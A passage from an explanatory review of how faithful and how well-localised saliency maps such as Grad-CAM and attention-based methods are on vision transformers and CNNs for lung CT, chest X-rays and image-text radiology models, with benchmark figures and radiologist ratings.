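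The benchmark is less informative for a doctor who wants to know what the network used. Its main faithfulness measure gave every method a score near zero, so it did not distinguish between them. Its stability results also depended on the software. Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 scored 1.94 on a measure of how much the map changes after small changes to the image, compared with 0.27 on ResNet-50. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 photographs with their own implementation, Grad-CAM on the ViT also scored 0.27.

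On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.93, AttnLRP 0.83, and rollout 0.64, which is barely above the rate for a random point. AttnLRP and rollout were run only on that network. AttnLRP's published software has no specific rules for the kinds of attention in Swin, PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT or EfficientViT, so a developer who uses one of those networks can't simply switch to AttnLRP.

### Lung CT and chest X-rays

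The evidence from medical images is more limited. In *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) compared Grad-CAM on four CNNs and a ViT that classified lung CT slices as normal, benign or malignant. Panboonyuen states in the abstract and discussion that Grad-CAM becomes much less faithful on the ViT because the model's attention is not local, but describes the ViT's maps as the most precise when analyzing ten example slices. They pinpointed malignant areas, while the ResNets' maps were diffuse and DenseNet-161's often highlighted the edge of the image. On one normal slice, the ViT's map highlighted the background.

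The two statements could both be true, since a map can highlight the tumour and still misrepresent the network. Panboonyuen defines measures that could test for this, including the drop in confidence after masking the highlighted region, but reports no scores for them, and only five of the ten slices were malignant. The paper is therefore weak evidence for either view.

On X-rays from COVID-QU-Ex, a public collection, the type of network made little difference to how well Grad-CAM located the marked region. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) took as many of each map's brightest pixels as the region contains and measured the share that fell inside it. Grad-CAM scored 0.221 on DenseNet-121, 0.195 on ViT-B/16 and 0.203 on a larger ViT. Chapagai and colleagues, by contrast, found a clearly lower hit rate on their ViT than on DenseNet-121.

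The most useful comparison is *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, by Wollek, Graf and colleagues, because it tests two explanation methods on the same transformer. They trained a ViT on chest X-rays and compared Grad-CAM with the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues. Their deletion test avoided black squares by filling the gaps with patches from an X-ray on which the network had no confidence in a pneumothorax. The first four rows below come from a collection with outlined pneumothoraces, and the last two from ratings by three radiologists:

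| | Grad-CAM | Attention-based map |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, most important patches removed first (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Average confidence, least important patches removed first (higher is better) | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Share of highlighted area inside the pneumothorax | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Similarity between separately trained networks (SSIM) | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Rated useful, all predictions | 82 of 210 | 99 of 210 |
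| Rated useful, wrong predictions | 27 of 90 | 41 of 90 |

The deletion results are good evidence that the attention-based map was more faithful to this network, and the same pattern held on two other collections. Both methods localised poorly, so the attention-based map's advantage is mainly that it better reflects what the network used.

The radiologists' preference is less certain. One specialist with more than ten years' experience and two trainees rated 70 X-rays with each kind of map. Their ratings were nearly identical when the network had correctly found a pneumothorax (46 and 47 of 90). They detected 86 pneumothoraces in 135 readings with the attention-based map, compared with 83 before they saw it. Three extra detections could easily be chance, and Wollek and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

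The study also included a few artificial maps drawn from the true outlines. When the network had missed the pneumothorax, the radiologists rated these maps not useful in 26 of 30 cases, even though the maps marked the disease. Usefulness ratings evidently measure something other than whether a map marks the right place, perhaps whether it agrees with the prediction beside it.

Both methods highlighted chest tubes on some X-rays instead of the pneumothorax.

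### When the class is a written finding

Some medical models have no fixed list of diagnoses. They learn from images paired with reports, and turn an image and a sentence into two vectors that are close together if the sentence fits the image. A user can type "pleural effusion" and use the similarity between the two vectors as a score. Because this similarity is differentiable, Grad-CAM can use it in place of a class score to draw a heatmap for any finding the user can describe.

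Many of these models compare the vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their length. Suppose that the image vector $v$ is the plain average of the vectors in the final grid, and that $t$ is the sentence's vector:

$$s = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert t \rVert}$$

Doubling $v$ does not change $s$, so the gradient satisfies

$$\sum_k v_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial v_k} = 0$$

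The left side is also the total of the unrectified Grad-CAM map, so the map adds up to zero for every image and every sentence, however high the similarity. The ReLU then keeps only the cells that raise the similarity and hides the ones that exactly cancel them. If every cell matched the sentence perfectly, the similarity would be 1 and the map would be blank. A finding that affects both lungs evenly could cause a milder form of this problem.

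Without the division by length, the score is $v \cdot t$, and each of the $Z$ cells contributes its own product with $t$, divided by $Z$. This score has the same form as the pooling head's, with the sentence's vector in place of learned weights. In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) describe a CT model that averages its final grid and omits the division by length. They made this change for accuracy, and it raised the model's AUROC on findings in a public CT collection from 0.817 to 0.848. If the remaining steps between the grid and the similarity are linear, the change would also make the Grad-CAM map add up to the score, apart from any constant.

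Other models use attention to pass information between words and image patches, so a patch's importance depends on the accompanying words. Chefer and colleagues designed their 2021 method for these models too, and it uses separate tables for how words influence patches and how patches influence words.

Published maps for image-and-text models are mostly illustrations. *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows Grad-CAM maps for seven findings, comparing a model that learned from radiologists' eye movements with two earlier models. Dashed circles on the X-rays mark the disease. Such pictures are evidence only of plausibility. The paper calls the maps attention visualisations, although Grad-CAM maps differ from attention weights.

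The same written finding can also mean different things in different hospitals. The GreenRFM paper reports that radiologists in China reread scans labelled positive for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest) in the public collection, and would have reported the condition in only 33.9 percent of them. A model trained on the original reports could therefore output a diagnosis that the local radiologists would not make, even if its heatmap highlights the right structure and accurately shows what the model relied on. Hospitals also word the same finding differently. One writes "mosaic attenuation pattern" where another describes patchy differences in lung density. The two phrases give different vectors and may give different heatmaps of the same scan, which a developer can check by running both.
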